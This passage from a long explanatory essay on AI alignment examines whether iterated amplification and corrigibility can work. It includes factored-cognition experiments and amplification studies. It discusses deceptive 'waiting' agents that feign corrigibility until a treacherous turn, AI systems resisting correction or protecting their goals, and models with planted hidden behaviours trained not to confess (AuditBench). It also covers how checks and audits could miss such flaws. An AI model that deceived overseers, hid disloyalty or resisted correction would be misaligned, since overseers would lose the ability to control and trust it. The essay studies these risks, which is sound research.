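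Some questions raise no difficulty, such as the essay's example of whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A doesn't know the answer, so H asks A how to measure solubility, and then how much of each dissolves in a litre. A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so H can reply that sugar is about six times as soluble.

At the other extreme, Christiano supposes that H's brain contains a random function, which gives a yes or a no for every sequence of ones and zeros. H has to hear the whole sequence before answering, at one digit per second, so H can hear 86,400 digits in a day. No number of copies working for one day each can answer for a sequence of 86,401 digits, because a random function's answer for part of a sequence gives no information about its answer for the whole. A concept like curved spacetime is somewhere between these examples. It has parts that people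 can learn separately, but somebody may have to hold many of them in mind at once to use it.

Zhu suggests that the workers could keep a shared external memory. A group that didn't know calculus might design a rocket by acting "much like ants in an ant colony", with the knowledge stored in the memory rather than in any worker. Zhu admits some confusion about the details. The suggestion comes close to what Yudkowsky fears, since an ant doesn't know what the colony is doing. Zhu lists as one of the agenda's open problems whether people can safely split every task they care about without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors".

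Christiano wanted experiments to settle whether people can divide up thinking in this way. He didn't plan to test Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought teams of short-lived workers could do things that looked even harder to him, but he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expected to fail. The two would then look for simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

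### Splitting tasks among people

The research organisation Ought (2018) began studying this under the name "factored cognition". Its researchers asked whether they could answer difficult questions by dividing the work into small pieces and giving each piece to somebody who didn't know the overall task. By July 2018 they had built two prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, for organising such work.

By October 2019 they had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week, but they had switched from dividing up a task to dividing up the evaluation of an expert's answer. They also tried using language models to split questions, and got 30 per cent accuracy on a set of complex questions.

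In a later experiment, the researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. The participants could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by finding implausible steps. But they disagreed a lot about individual steps, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. If participants judged each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, they would judge all five steps correctly only 59 per cent of the time, and the reasoning behind a physics textbook has far more than five steps.

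A related experiment, *Solving math problems by relay*, gave each participant ten minutes on a problem before passing it on. One participant described opening a ten-page document of failed attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read it. This participant made the most progress when someone earlier had left a small, clear job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the experiment's authors later said there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question.

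These results neither support nor refute Christiano's hopes. The participants had ten minutes, which is much less than a day, and amplification would use far larger trees of workers than anyone can recruit. But the participants often couldn't learn enough in their allotted time to add anything, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky predicted.

### Experiments with language models

Language models read faster than people, and short working lives may hinder them less. *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026) reports that a new AI agent working on an open problem with a thorough handoff document did better than one that kept the full history of a long session. The new agent didn't return to dead ends. This is one person's experience, and the new agent could presumably understand the whole document, which Yudkowsky's workers can't do.

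Developers can also have one model write the plan for splitting a task. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes a technique called decomposed prompting, in which a model writes a short program whose steps send simpler questions to separate helpers. One test task was to join the third letter of each word in a list. For "cheap hotel near Lisbon", helpers would find e, t, a and s, and another helper would join them into "etas". The technique helps with tasks like this, but people already know how to split them, and a single helper could easily understand the whole job.

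Models can pass work to a computer as well as to other models. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) compared ordinary chat models that could write and run code with models trained at great expense to reason at length. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models, by up to 22.9 per cent for one model and 35.7 per cent on one task. They planned in words and left exact calculation and long searches to the code. A weak agent can therefore gain a lot from a tool that does what the agent can't, though here the agent wrote the program and understood its purpose.

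In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) provide measurable conditions for starting from a weak agent. They tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems with hidden tests for the answers. The model solved 67.0 per cent of the problems with one attempt. With eight attempts, it solved 79.0 per cent at least once. A selection procedure that used model calls to reject and compare attempts, without access to the hidden tests, reached 76.4 per cent, which is 78.3 per cent of the gain possible from eight attempts.

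Their theory separates two abilities. The model must sometimes propose a useful step, and something must recognise a useful step slightly more often than chance. If both hold at every step, developers can use repetition to make each choice as reliable as they like, and a long chain of choices can then succeed. A chain of 1,000 steps fails at most one time in ten if each step fails at most once in 10,000. The theory is close to Zhu's claim that hard insights are chains of easy ones, but it states the conditions this requires.

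When the second ability is weak, selection can require many more votes. With another model, Qwen3.6-27B, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the attempts the same but gave the selector more information about the software. Its advantage over chance in comparing two attempts rose from 4 to 9 percentage points, and the share of the gain it recovered rose from 24 to 40 per cent. By their formula, guaranteeing 95 per cent reliability on one comparison takes about 940 independent votes with an advantage of 4 points and about 185 with 9 points, while votes don't help if there is no advantage.

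No selector can pick a useful step that the model never proposes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call such cases blind spots, and they show that the success rate then approaches a limit with further sampling, which may be well below 100 per cent. A blind spot is an obstruction in Christiano's sense if splitting the task doesn't remove it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues didn't test whether splitting helps, because their model attempted each whole problem eight times and never divided it among copies.

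The experiments make it plausible that a fairly weak agent can be capable enough to start from for tasks like programming, where someone or something can recognise a good answer. They don't show whether this is true in Yudkowsky's case, where a team has to work with a concept that none of its members can understand.

### What corrigibility adds when ability is short

If "aligned" means having the right values, a corrigible starting agent needs less ability than an aligned one. Christiano notes in *Capability amplification* that an agent, however clever, may not be able to learn what someone values from a day with them. But it doesn't need to know this to remain under human control. He thinks an otherwise excellent agent with only a minimal understanding of human values would be acceptable, because it could help people work out and act on their values later. Until then it would have to be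 especially conservative, or risk doing things that people consider terrible.

This advantage disappears in Christiano's own sense of "aligned", because an aligned agent may also know little about what H wants. Neither alignment nor corrigibility makes an agent better at calculus. If a team of aligned workers and a team of corrigible ones had the same abilities and one day each, they would face the same obstructions in writing the textbook on relativity.

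The corrigible team might even get less done. A worker who is extremely cautious about whether they are helping should stop and ask when they can't tell what a step is for. If H doesn't understand the step either, nobody up the chain can answer the question. The workers can then refuse to continue, which limits the team to what its members understand, or trust the rules and carry on, which puts them in the position of Yudkowsky's dog.

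## Whether training can make the starting agent corrigible on every input

An approximately corrigible starting agent is good enough only if it never makes an error that H can't correct. Training would have to rule out such errors on every input the agent will receive. In February 2018, Christiano wrote that the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible.

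### Three questions about corrigibility

In the comments under *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Christiano suspected that he and Yudkowsky were talking about different things, and he separated three questions:

1. Can developers combine several agents into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimisation?
2. How much bigger must a model be if it has to behave corrigibly on all inputs as well as do its task?
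3. If developers train a model to be corrigible in one situation, how likely is it to stay corrigible in a new one?

Christiano guessed that half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about safe amplification and half was about whether anything like gradient descent can give a worst-case guarantee. He thought Yudkowsky was mostly imagining a third question, which involved relying on a kind of carry-over. Christiano wrote "I don't care about question 3" and had not seriously discussed relying on that carry-over for more than four years.

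When a reader later asked why, Christiano said that "don't care" was much too strong. He does care whether corrigibility carries over to new situations, because many other approaches depend on it. His own plan doesn't, because he wants it to work under more pessimistic assumptions, a preference he explains in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for preventing an AI from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction depend on what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He would like a training method that works regardless, so that nobody can tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that behaves this way.

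This is a demanding standard. Suppose developers have trained a booking assistant on trips costing up to $5,000, and a client asks it to arrange a $50,000 conference. Developers who rely on the third question would hope that the assistant still asks H, as it did in training. Christiano wants them to train the assistant on such requests too, and to search for any request that would make it fail to ask H before a client makes that request.

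The third question may arise again in another form. A commenter in a discussion with Wei Dai argued that an agent can consult H about a dangerous action only if it recognises the action as one H would consider important. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each such action and considers 20,000 of them, it will miss about 20 and won't ask H about those. The agent learns from examples which actions are important, so it has to generalise correctly. Christiano's plan can avoid relying on correct generalisation only if the search for bad inputs finds the cases where the agent generalises wrongly.

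### Squiggles

Yudkowsky doubted that training could produce behaviour this exact. He expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, meaning odd behaviour on inputs that look normal. He was thinking of adversarial examples, such as a photograph altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network mislabel it. He accepted that gradient descent could eventually produce human-level thinking, as natural selection did, but he didn't think developers could remove the squiggles with the computing power they were likely to have.

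He thought squiggles would matter more in a powerful AI because it would keep producing unusual inputs for itself. A plan that achieves a difficult goal is very unusual compared with a random plan, and thinking about it may take the network far from its training examples. Some squiggles might even grow into what he called daemons, optimisers inside the network with their own aims.

Christiano agreed that a network trained on normal inputs may do badly on strange ones, but he would train it on "precisely the weird inputs" that the system generates. Developers would retrain the network whenever those inputs change as the system becomes more capable.

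He also guessed that the smallest network that labels all altered photographs correctly is probably bigger than the smallest one that labels most of them correctly. But he thought training on altered photographs would probably succeed with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. This is the second of his three questions, applied to a task where researchers can measure the answer.

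Retraining works only if people survive the errors that show it is needed. Christiano considered surviving them the harder problem, because a network might fail very rarely but do so by deciding that "now is the time to dismantle the mechanism" for correcting it. He relied on the wide safety margin he had described to Yudkowsky, arguing that many different models would never choose actions well suited to breaking the training process.

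Christiano also thought that developers have to exclude malign failures, but that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. In a benign failure, the system meets something new and performs badly, as when an assistant misreads an odd passport photograph. Such failures could still be disastrous if the stakes were high enough. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but uses its intelligence for a goal nobody intended, such as skilfully hiding bookings from H.

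The distinction between benign and malign errors is less clear when a system searches widely for whatever H would prefer, because the search can turn a small benign error about H into a malign result. Christiano hoped the distinction would be sharper for agents that aim to be corrigible than for agents that aim for the best possible outcome, but he called this highly speculative.

### From a good average to a worst-case guarantee

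Christiano wanted every agent in the sequence to satisfy two guarantees. The performance guarantee is that the agent does well on average at its tasks. The control guarantee is that the agent never chooses an action, on any input, because the action is bad for its overseer. Developers can estimate average performance from a sample of tasks, but for the control guarantee they need a way to find very rare failures. Christiano proposed using the amplified agent to find them.

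Let A be the existing agent and B the new agent that developers are training. The check works roughly like this:

1. Developers ask the amplified agent, Amplify(A), to find an input on which B would behave malignly, if any exists.
2. If Amplify(A) finds one, they use it in B's training, which changes B.
3. They ask again about the changed B, and keep asking throughout training. Christiano suggested that this should be about half of all the tasks they give Amplify(A).
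4. When the searches stop finding anything, they freeze B and search for much longer.
5. If they still find nothing, they conclude that B is safe to use in the next round.

Christiano warned that the request in the first step wouldn't work in that literal form, and one of his research goals was to find a version that would.

Suppose B misbehaves on one input in a billion. Developers who tried inputs at random would need about a billion attempts to see it happen once. But if Amplify(A) finds a bad input nine times out of ten when there is one, the chance that six independent searches all miss is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A checker that fails 10 per cent of the time therefore wastes 10 per cent of the searches, rather than leaving B to fail on 10 per cent of inputs. Christiano called this step from an average-case guarantee to a worst-case guarantee "the magic we want".

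Dai objected that the searches may not be independent. Suppose B could be any of 1,000 agents, and Amplify(A) can find the flaw in all of them except the one that developers are actually training. It succeeds on 99.9 per cent of the possible agents, but it will miss the flaw every time developers ask it to check B. Amplify(A) still satisfies both guarantees, because it does well on average and does no harmful optimisation itself. Dai concluded that the induction needs a third guarantee, that each amplified agent can detect violations by any agent it may have to check.

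Christiano replied that Dai's average wrongly included the other 999 agents, which nobody asks Amplify(A) about. Developers ask about the actual B repeatedly, so if Amplify(A) fails on B, it fails at about half of its work and its average performance is terrible.

Such a failure would therefore count as bad performance, but training also has to correct it. Christiano appealed to results about online learning, in which a program learns from a sequence of tasks as they arrive. These results limit the program's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than the best model in some comparison group. Suppose the regret after T tasks is at most √T extra mistakes. After 10,000 tasks, that is at most 100 extra mistakes, or 1 per cent of the total number of tasks, and after a million tasks, at most 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. So if some learnable model could do the checking well, the agent in training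 will eventually do it almost as well on average, even if the tasks keep changing.

Dai pointed out that such a bound limits only the total. If a program has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than the bound allows, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding the bound. Christiano agreed and said that developers would then have to run the check 1,001 times, but that these checks would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. Dai also asked how it helped to know that most versions of B were safe, since if 99 per cent of several hundred versions are safe, a few are not. Christiano proposed freezing one version and checking it for longer.

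Christiano's argument still assumes that some learnable model can do the checking well. Dai asked how anyone would know this, particularly if B changed into something no such model could check. Christiano replied that if developers have no way to train an agent they can certify as safe, "then we are just screwed anyway". He also thought adversarial training would probably work if it didn't matter how hard the overseer's job was. So most of the difficulty is in giving the overseer a task it can do.

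The way the checker learns from its mistakes has a related gap. Christiano proposed having Amplify(A) evaluate a random sample of A's answers. If A wrongly reports that part of a plan is harmless, and Amplify(A) can't detect the harm either, training will reward the wrong answer. Christiano's reply to Dai therefore applies only to a checker that has the ability to find B's flaw but hasn't yet learned to do so.

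### When the checker is a person

In the first round, H does the checking with little or no help, so an unaided person may have to find the inputs on which the first capable agent would behave malignly.

Christiano's remedies were not designed for this case. In his replies in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he says that identifying when an agent is likely to do harm "obviously requires a smarter agent", which he hopes to get by induction and amplification, but no amplification has happened before the first round. He also thought that safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined training models much smarter than the overseer. That may be an accurate picture of the first agent, at least in areas where it knows more than H.

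He acknowledged the problem when discussing how developers could carry trust from one round to the next. If they have a trustworthy model of the first step, they may be able to prove things about the second step, and then use the second to prove things about the third. But they still need a way to trust the first step. For that, he suggested restricting it to a small range of questions, training a weaker model, or replacing the human with a simple, explicit core of reasoning. The first two suggestions make the agent easier to check by limiting what it can do, so they may leave it less capable than amplification requires.

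The main argument of Dai's prize-winning post was a doubt that H could teach corrigibility safely. It begins with a dilemma about how much H should see at once. People aren't secure systems, and a long, strange input might confuse H or persuade H of something terrible. Developers can protect H by showing only small, simple pieces of a task, but H's understanding of what people want may not work on small pieces.

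Dai compared this with translation. A translator learns a great deal from reading whole sentences in context, but can't use most of that knowledge when shown one word at a time. Nor can the translator simply write the knowledge down, because much of it isn't open to introspection.

Being helpful may be similar. Suppose a client mentions that her father uses a wheelchair, and two messages later asks for somewhere cheap for him to stay near the office. If H reads the whole conversation, H will look for a hotel without steps. If H sees only "list hotels under $100 within 500 metres of this address", H won't think of steps. Dai expected agents trained this way to be too literal. They would also fail to ask for clarification, because someone with a shallow understanding of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous.

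A large enough team of such agents could learn about people from other sources, such as books, recordings and interviews. Dai objected that if the agents contribute little except following instructions literally, developers might as well use ordinary machine learning on the same sources. Dai also argued that interviews raise the same dilemma again, because long conversations could corrupt the people interviewed and short ones won't convey enough. Dai concluded that there is no safe way to learn corrigibility, or at least none that Dai could see.

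Christiano called this a reasonable response to what he had published, but not a decisive objection to his current thinking. He had meant that a corrigible agent helps its user to the best of its ability, not that it must reach a certain level of skill. An agent that takes everything literally can therefore be corrigible, and amplification should make it better at understanding its user and noticing ambiguity. Dai acknowledged misunderstanding the word "corrigible" and added a note to the post, but asked whether anybody could settle their disagreement without building such a system, and doubted that a small project could do it.

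Christiano's clarification helps a great deal if H is only a teacher, because the first agent may then begin with a poor understanding of people, but it helps less if H is also the checker. Suppose an agent proposes to move the booking records to a new server, close the old account and issue new passwords. H might approve each step separately and find afterwards that nobody gave H a new password. H would have to see the steps together to notice the danger, but pieces small enough to protect H may be too small to show how the steps combine.

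Dai also argued that when the world changes after deployment, an agent may begin to make mistakes it didn't make in training, and people may be "horribly slow" to correct it compared with how fast AIs think. Developers would then have to hold their systems back and fall behind competitors, or continue without enough human feedback.

Christiano agreed that every machine-learning system needs new training data when circumstances change. But he was fairly optimistic that the lowest-level agents could learn enough from people to stay reliable in any circumstances, particularly if developers could break every question down into very simple ones. If iterated amplification works at all, he thought there was more than a 50 per cent chance of either achieving this or removing the human altogether. Dai, however, thought that using such simple questions would leave out most of what H knows.

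In an April 2018 comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had yet pinned down a useful concept of corrigibility, and said he knew of no training regime that he believed would ensure it. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility turned out not to be safely learnable.

Zhu had argued that nobody can prove worst-case bounds on corrigibility without a clear concept of what an agent is. Christiano didn't think that developers needed a complete definition first. He answered that people can build an object that moves with the wind without giving it a definition of wind, or even having a complete one themselves. They only have to know enough about wind to design a sail. This is a fair point about design, but proving that an agent will be corrigible on every input requires knowing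 more than designing one does.

### Ninety-nine per cent corrigible

Zhu asked Christiano about an agent that spends 99 per cent of its thought doing exactly what a corrigible agent would do, and the other 1 per cent working out whether it is still being tested and how to rebel if it isn't. This is a version of the waiting agent. Zhu thought there were so many ways to hide the 1 per cent that developers would have to understand everything the agent was thinking, and that existing techniques were far from making that possible.

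For the starting agent, the important question is whether H can detect this kind of agent. That is separate from whether such an agent counts against the claim that corrigible agents become more corrigible. Christiano disagreed that detection requires complete understanding, and proposed three remedies that developers could combine.

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for situations in which the agent would rebel, and developers train the agent on those situations. This can miss failures because the world contains more situations than anyone can test. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth type of failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The twenty-fifth would then take about a year to find and the thirty-fifth about a thousand years, but the agent might run into the thirty-fifth by accident on its first day of work.

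The adversary therefore needs an advantage over the real world in triggering incorrigible behaviour. Developers could let it change the network's internal activity directly, instead of having to find a real input with the same effect. It could describe a whole class of situations without constructing one in detail. It could share weights with the agent, like the explainer in informed oversight, so that it recognises the same chances to rebel. Or developers could give it an easier task, such as finding any input that leads to a remotely suspicious thought.

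Verification tries to prove something about many inputs at once, instead of testing them one at a time. Suppose a simple program approves a payment when 2x + 50 is more than 1,000, where x is the price in dollars. If x is between 0 and 400, then 2x + 50 is between 50 and 850, so the program approves no payment in that range, and nobody has to test each price. With larger programs, the calculated ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. For example, x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as separate ranges can conclude only that the result is between −400 and 400.

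Christiano thought this problem might be manageable if developers trained the network to be easy to verify and the property had plenty of slack. He was more worried about what to verify, because nobody has a formula for "catastrophe". Developers could use a slow, careful model of the overseer as the standard. A commenter objected that verification normally requires consulting the standard a huge number of times, and that consulting this one would take a lot of computation. Christiano replied that if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the agent's task is hard to learn, verification might add little to the total computation. The commenter agreed that the extra computation was not a clear obstacle.

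Developers could use interpretability to look inside the network for the calculation of whether to rebel. Christiano illustrated this by imagining aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always solve the problems, so tests of their behaviour show nothing wrong. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

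This remedy relies on the fact that gradient descent makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something useful on the training examples. A competent rebellion needs intelligence, so it has to use parts that are active during training, when developers can examine them. Christiano warned that this reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong, and that developers shouldn't rely on it too heavily. If they keep training away every bad thought they can recognise, they may be left with the ones they can't. He thought that unless developers had great faith in their methods, they should treat finding even one bad thought as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

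Zhu objected that adversarial training makes it risky for the agent to act on the 1 per cent but doesn't stop it from watching cautiously for a safer moment, and that interpretability doesn't help with thoughts nobody can detect. Zhu didn't understand verification well enough to comment on it. Christiano replied that developers need to be much more likely to find a problematic input in training than the agent is to meet one afterwards. They don't have to make such an agent impossible, and how good they need to be depends on how common such agents are to begin with.

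The chance that a network which passes the checks is a waiting agent depends heavily on how common waiting agents are among the networks that do well in training. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of those networks are corrigible and half are waiting, and that the checks catch 99 per cent of the waiting ones. A network that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being a waiting agent. If 999 in every 1,000 are waiting agents, that chance rises to about 91 per cent with the same checks.

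*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes a similar point about the learning process. Gradient descent isn't adversarial, so a rare misaligned model that could survive training does no harm unless training happens to produce it. Developers therefore need to know how common such models are, much more than whether any exist. This supports Christiano against anyone who demands that no dangerous network be possible, but it also makes his case depend on a frequency that neither he nor Zhu had any way to estimate. Zhu observed that thinking about rebellion wastes effort, so gradient descent should slightly favour an agent that spends all its thought on the task. Christiano didn't think this was enough by itself to make rebellious agents rare.

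Some standards fall between the average and the worst case. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* mentions one used for large websites, where companies measure how slow the service is at a chosen percentile. A company might require 99.9 per cent of pages to load within a second and ignore the rest. This works because a slow page does little damage, but the inputs that matter for Zhu's agent could all fall in the remaining 0.1 per cent.

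### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can now measure how well some of these remedies work by hiding flaws in models and asking auditors to find them. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours, some subtle and others obvious. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examines each model with the tools it is given, and the researchers can compare the tools by how often it finds the hidden behaviours.

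The most effective tools had other models write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which is close to the search that adversarial training needs. Tools for looking inside the network could help, but the investigator did best with tools that used only the model's answers. Some tools that worked well alone didn't improve the investigator's results. Amplification could have the same problem, since it depends on a whole system making good use of its parts.

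The audits' success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the flaw. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better adversarial training made the audits harder still. Unlike honest developers, these trainers were trying to hide something, but the result fits Christiano's warning that training can remove the signs people know to look for without removing the problem.

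The audits also fall far short of a worst-case guarantee. Even if an auditor found the flaw in all 56 models, this would be weak evidence that it never misses one, because an auditor that misses one flaw in 20 would still have a perfect run about 6 per cent of the time. People had also thought of these flaws and knew how to plant them, while H has to worry about flaws that nobody has thought of. Audits of this kind don't test verification, because finding a flaw doesn't prove that none remains.

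*AuditBench* changes one assumption of the 2018 debate, that H has to work alone in the first round. A language model can now write the prompts, question the new agent and examine the results. But H then has to trust that model, which could overlook a flaw by mistake or on purpose. If the model is reliable enough for H to depend on, it is in effect the starting agent, and H needs some other way to check it.

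## Whether corrigibility is a basin of attraction

No audit can show that a starting agent has no flaws, so developers should expect theirs to have some. Christiano hopes that a sufficiently corrigible agent will improve anyway, because it will help people find and remove its flaws. He describes corrigibility as having a broad "basin of attraction", which is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end point, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If corrigibility works like this, the first agent only has to be corrigible enough to start inside the basin.

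### Christiano's argument

Christiano set out the argument informally in June 2017. With its premises numbered, it runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences.
2. An agent with a distorted version of H's preferences will therefore pass the distortion on, and its successors may add to it.
3. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share H's preferences, even if it doesn't fully share them itself.
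4. An agent that knows H's preferences only roughly still knows that H would want it to know them better.

Conclusion: the distortion shrinks from one corrigible agent to the next, so many different starting agents end up in the same place.

Suppose a booking agent wrongly believes that H enjoys stopovers. If booking stopovers is one of the agent's own goals, it will want the next agent to share that goal. A corrigible agent with the same false belief wants the next agent to book whatever H really likes, so it will help H check what the next agent believes, even if it doesn't suspect that its own belief about stopovers is wrong.

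Christiano thought many people were too pessimistic about alignment because they pictured AI systems crossing a balance beam, where any false move is fatal. He instead pictured them walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a system that strays a little up the side comes back down. He expected the same tendency to correct the small shifts in aims that can arise when developers combine many agents.

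He also called this picture a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would certainly make it stop being corrigible, and developers have to design agents so that the changes likely to occur don't have this effect. He thought act-based agents met this condition.

Gradient descent produces each successor in iterated amplification, so an existing agent that wants a better successor can influence the result only by helping H judge and train it. Rohin Shah defends the basin argument, but he accepts that a network won't stay corrigible if its training objective gives it no incentive to be.

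In the FAQ, Zhu relies on the basin claim and admits that nobody has proved it. A proof would have to specify where the basin ends, and Christiano gave only even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility to use in that analysis.

### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers helps to separate the different parts of the claim. Let e be an agent's error about what H wants, with 0 meaning no error, and suppose that each round of training adds 0.02 to it. If the agent passes on its own values, the next agent's error is

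e + 0.02.

If the agent helps H correct the error, and this removes half of it before the new error arrives, the next agent's error is

0.5e + 0.02.

Both versions start here with an error of 0.2.

| Rounds completed | Error if agents copy their values | Error if agents help to correct them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
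| 50 | 1.20 | 0.040 |

With correction, the error settles at 0.04, because halving it removes 0.02, the same amount that each round adds. But an agent that is too wrong about H may stop wanting correction. Suppose this happens when e is above 0.3. An error that starts at 0.28 then falls to 0.16 in the next round, while one that starts at 0.32 rises to 0.34 and keeps rising.

Finally, suppose that in each round the agent has a 1 per cent chance of ceasing to want correction, however small its error. The chance that it still wants correction after 100 rounds is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the risk per round would have to be about one in 2,000.

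Developers would want to know three numbers in the model: the width of the basin (the threshold of 0.3), the first agent's error (0.2), which determines whether it starts inside the basin, and the risk in each round that something knocks an agent out later (1 per cent). Christiano's argument is mainly about the width. The other two matter as well, because a wide basin doesn't help if the first agent starts outside it, and even a perfect first agent would face the 1 per cent risk in every round.

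Correction also has to be fast enough. If each round removed only 5 per cent of the old error, e would rise towards 0.4. An agent that started at 0.2 would pass the threshold in the fourteenth round, even without an accident.

The model's e measures errors about what H wants, such as the false belief about stopovers. The model assumes that agents inside the basin continue to want correction as much as before. In a real agent, this desire could weaken or change, a possibility that matters in most of the objections.

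### Whether deference is natural for an intelligent mind

Yudkowsky thinks that growing intelligence works against the wish to be corrected. In his July 2018 comments, he accepted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole. But he thought developers would find it very hard to get this core by training on human-labelled examples, because deference is an "anti-natural" way to think.

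Yudkowsky compares a corrigible superintelligence to one that believes 51 is prime, though 51 is 3 × 17. It would have to keep acting as if 51 were prime even when doing so cost it money. It could never learn otherwise, or learn to wall off the belief where it does no harm, and it would have to be brilliant at everything else. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind is possible and has a fairly simple design. But he doesn't expect anyone to get it by training a network on what people imagine would follow if 51 were prime, because the rest of what the network learns about arithmetic would be evidence against the belief.

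He doesn't think ordinary goals have this problem. Being good at reasoning doesn't settle what an agent should want, so a designer can supply a goal without contradicting anything the agent learns. But he thinks almost any detailed way of thinking leads an agent away from deferring to someone else.

Yudkowsky's other example is a person raised by baby-eating aliens to defer to them. He can imagine a person of average intelligence doing this, but he expects the deference to break down if the person becomes intelligent enough to understand the theory of rational choice, rewrite their own mind and model the aliens exactly. The person might still feel great respect for the aliens, but their own way of thinking doesn't imply deference. If he is right, the threshold in the toy model falls as agents become more able. A first agent could then start well inside the basin and end up outside it after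 enough rounds of amplification, even if its error never grew.

Both examples include a conflict that a corrigible agent might not have. The belief about 51 is false, so evidence keeps contradicting it, but no evidence can show that an agent is wrong to want what H wants. The person among the aliens cares about babies, and would have to give up something they value in order to defer. An agent whose only aim was to help H would give up nothing by letting H correct it.

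Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all systems will protect their goals, and he treated preferences about one's own goals as a rather strange exception. Christiano suspected that such preferences would be typical of powerful AI, as they are of humans, and saw no sign that they were unstable.

Yudkowsky's examples are more convincing if training also leaves the agent with other aims, which he expects because he thinks trained networks will have irregularities. The agent would then have something to lose by deferring, and would get better at noticing this as it became more intelligent.

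*Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) argues that most of corrigibility isn't anti-natural. It uses the term only for properties that can't be straightforwardly expressed as a ranking of final outcomes. On this definition, the only anti-natural part of corrigibility is that the agent must not resist changes to its goals. Designers could discourage the agent from creating a successor that resists correction in the same way as they could discourage it from steering an asteroid into the Earth, by giving it a general preference for outcomes that are easy to reverse.

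This matters because Christiano's argument is about successors. If *Simplifying Corrigibility* is right, developers could deal with successors through the agent's ordinary goals, and an agent that didn't resist modification and wanted roughly what people want would try to acquire the other desirable properties itself. The hard part would be getting the first agent not to resist modification. A commenter doubted that rankings of outcomes could capture those other properties, and asked how anyone could tell from the physical universe in 100 years whether somebody had manipulated him in 2032.

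Another commenter thought that even accepting modification could be natural for an agent whose goal is to bring about whatever people want. Such an agent would take an instruction to shut down as evidence that its research into what people want had gone badly wrong. The reply was that an agent that starts with a slightly wrong idea of "what people want" will resist having that idea changed. The commenter compared the agent to a scientist, who can make progress even when the true theory isn't among the candidates. But a mistaken goal, unlike a mistaken theory, might lead the agent to try to stop people from replacing it.

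Nobody has measured how strongly intelligence pushes against deference. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* suggests that MIRI could be franker about why it is so confident that alignment is difficult. MIRI could admit that its confidence looks odd and comes partly from technical intuitions developed in its own research, and add that people need not share this confidence to conclude that building superintelligence now would be reckless.

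Max Harms takes the argument seriously but wrote in 2024 that he knew of no published experiment demonstrating the effect. He thinks researchers should be able to look for it in fairly simple agents, such as one he calls Sleepy-Bot, whose only goal is to switch itself off. If learning to be competent makes agents protect themselves, training should push them away from goals like Sleepy-Bot's well before they can plan a rebellion.

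### Whether the first agent would land inside

Zhu doubted that an agent that appeared to be in the basin really was. In July 2018, he suspected that there was a broad basin of "seeming corrigible until you can perform a treacherous turn", but no broad basin of true corrigibility. Many different goals could lead a weak agent to act corrigible until it could perform such a turn.

Christiano answered that this has little bearing on whether true corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, because an agent that is waiting to rebel was never in the basin. An agent inside it would correct each small decline in its corrigibility, so it would take a separate failure to make the agent treacherous. Developers would still need to find and prevent such failures, which Christiano left to the worst-case techniques he hoped would detect hidden disloyalty.

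This answer preserves the claim about the basin's width, but Zhu's worry applies equally to the first agent's starting point. In the toy model, developers would measure e as 0.04 both for an agent that wants correction and for one that pretends to want it. Further rounds wouldn't reveal the difference, because the second agent would cooperate with every correction that didn't threaten its real goal.

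Zhu also described how an agent that serves only short-term preferences could acquire long-term aims. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should choose as if it were setting a policy for every similar situation. An agent that reasoned like this might pursue its user's long-term interests, because a policy of doing so would bring it more short-term reward on average. Zhu thought such an agent could end up hopelessly incorrigible. Christiano called the step "magical thinking". He said training would directly select against a policy that tried to increase its own future reward, unless the agent hid what it was doing, in which case it would be no different from any other agent waiting for an opportunity to act on its aims.

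### Goals that change when an agent thinks

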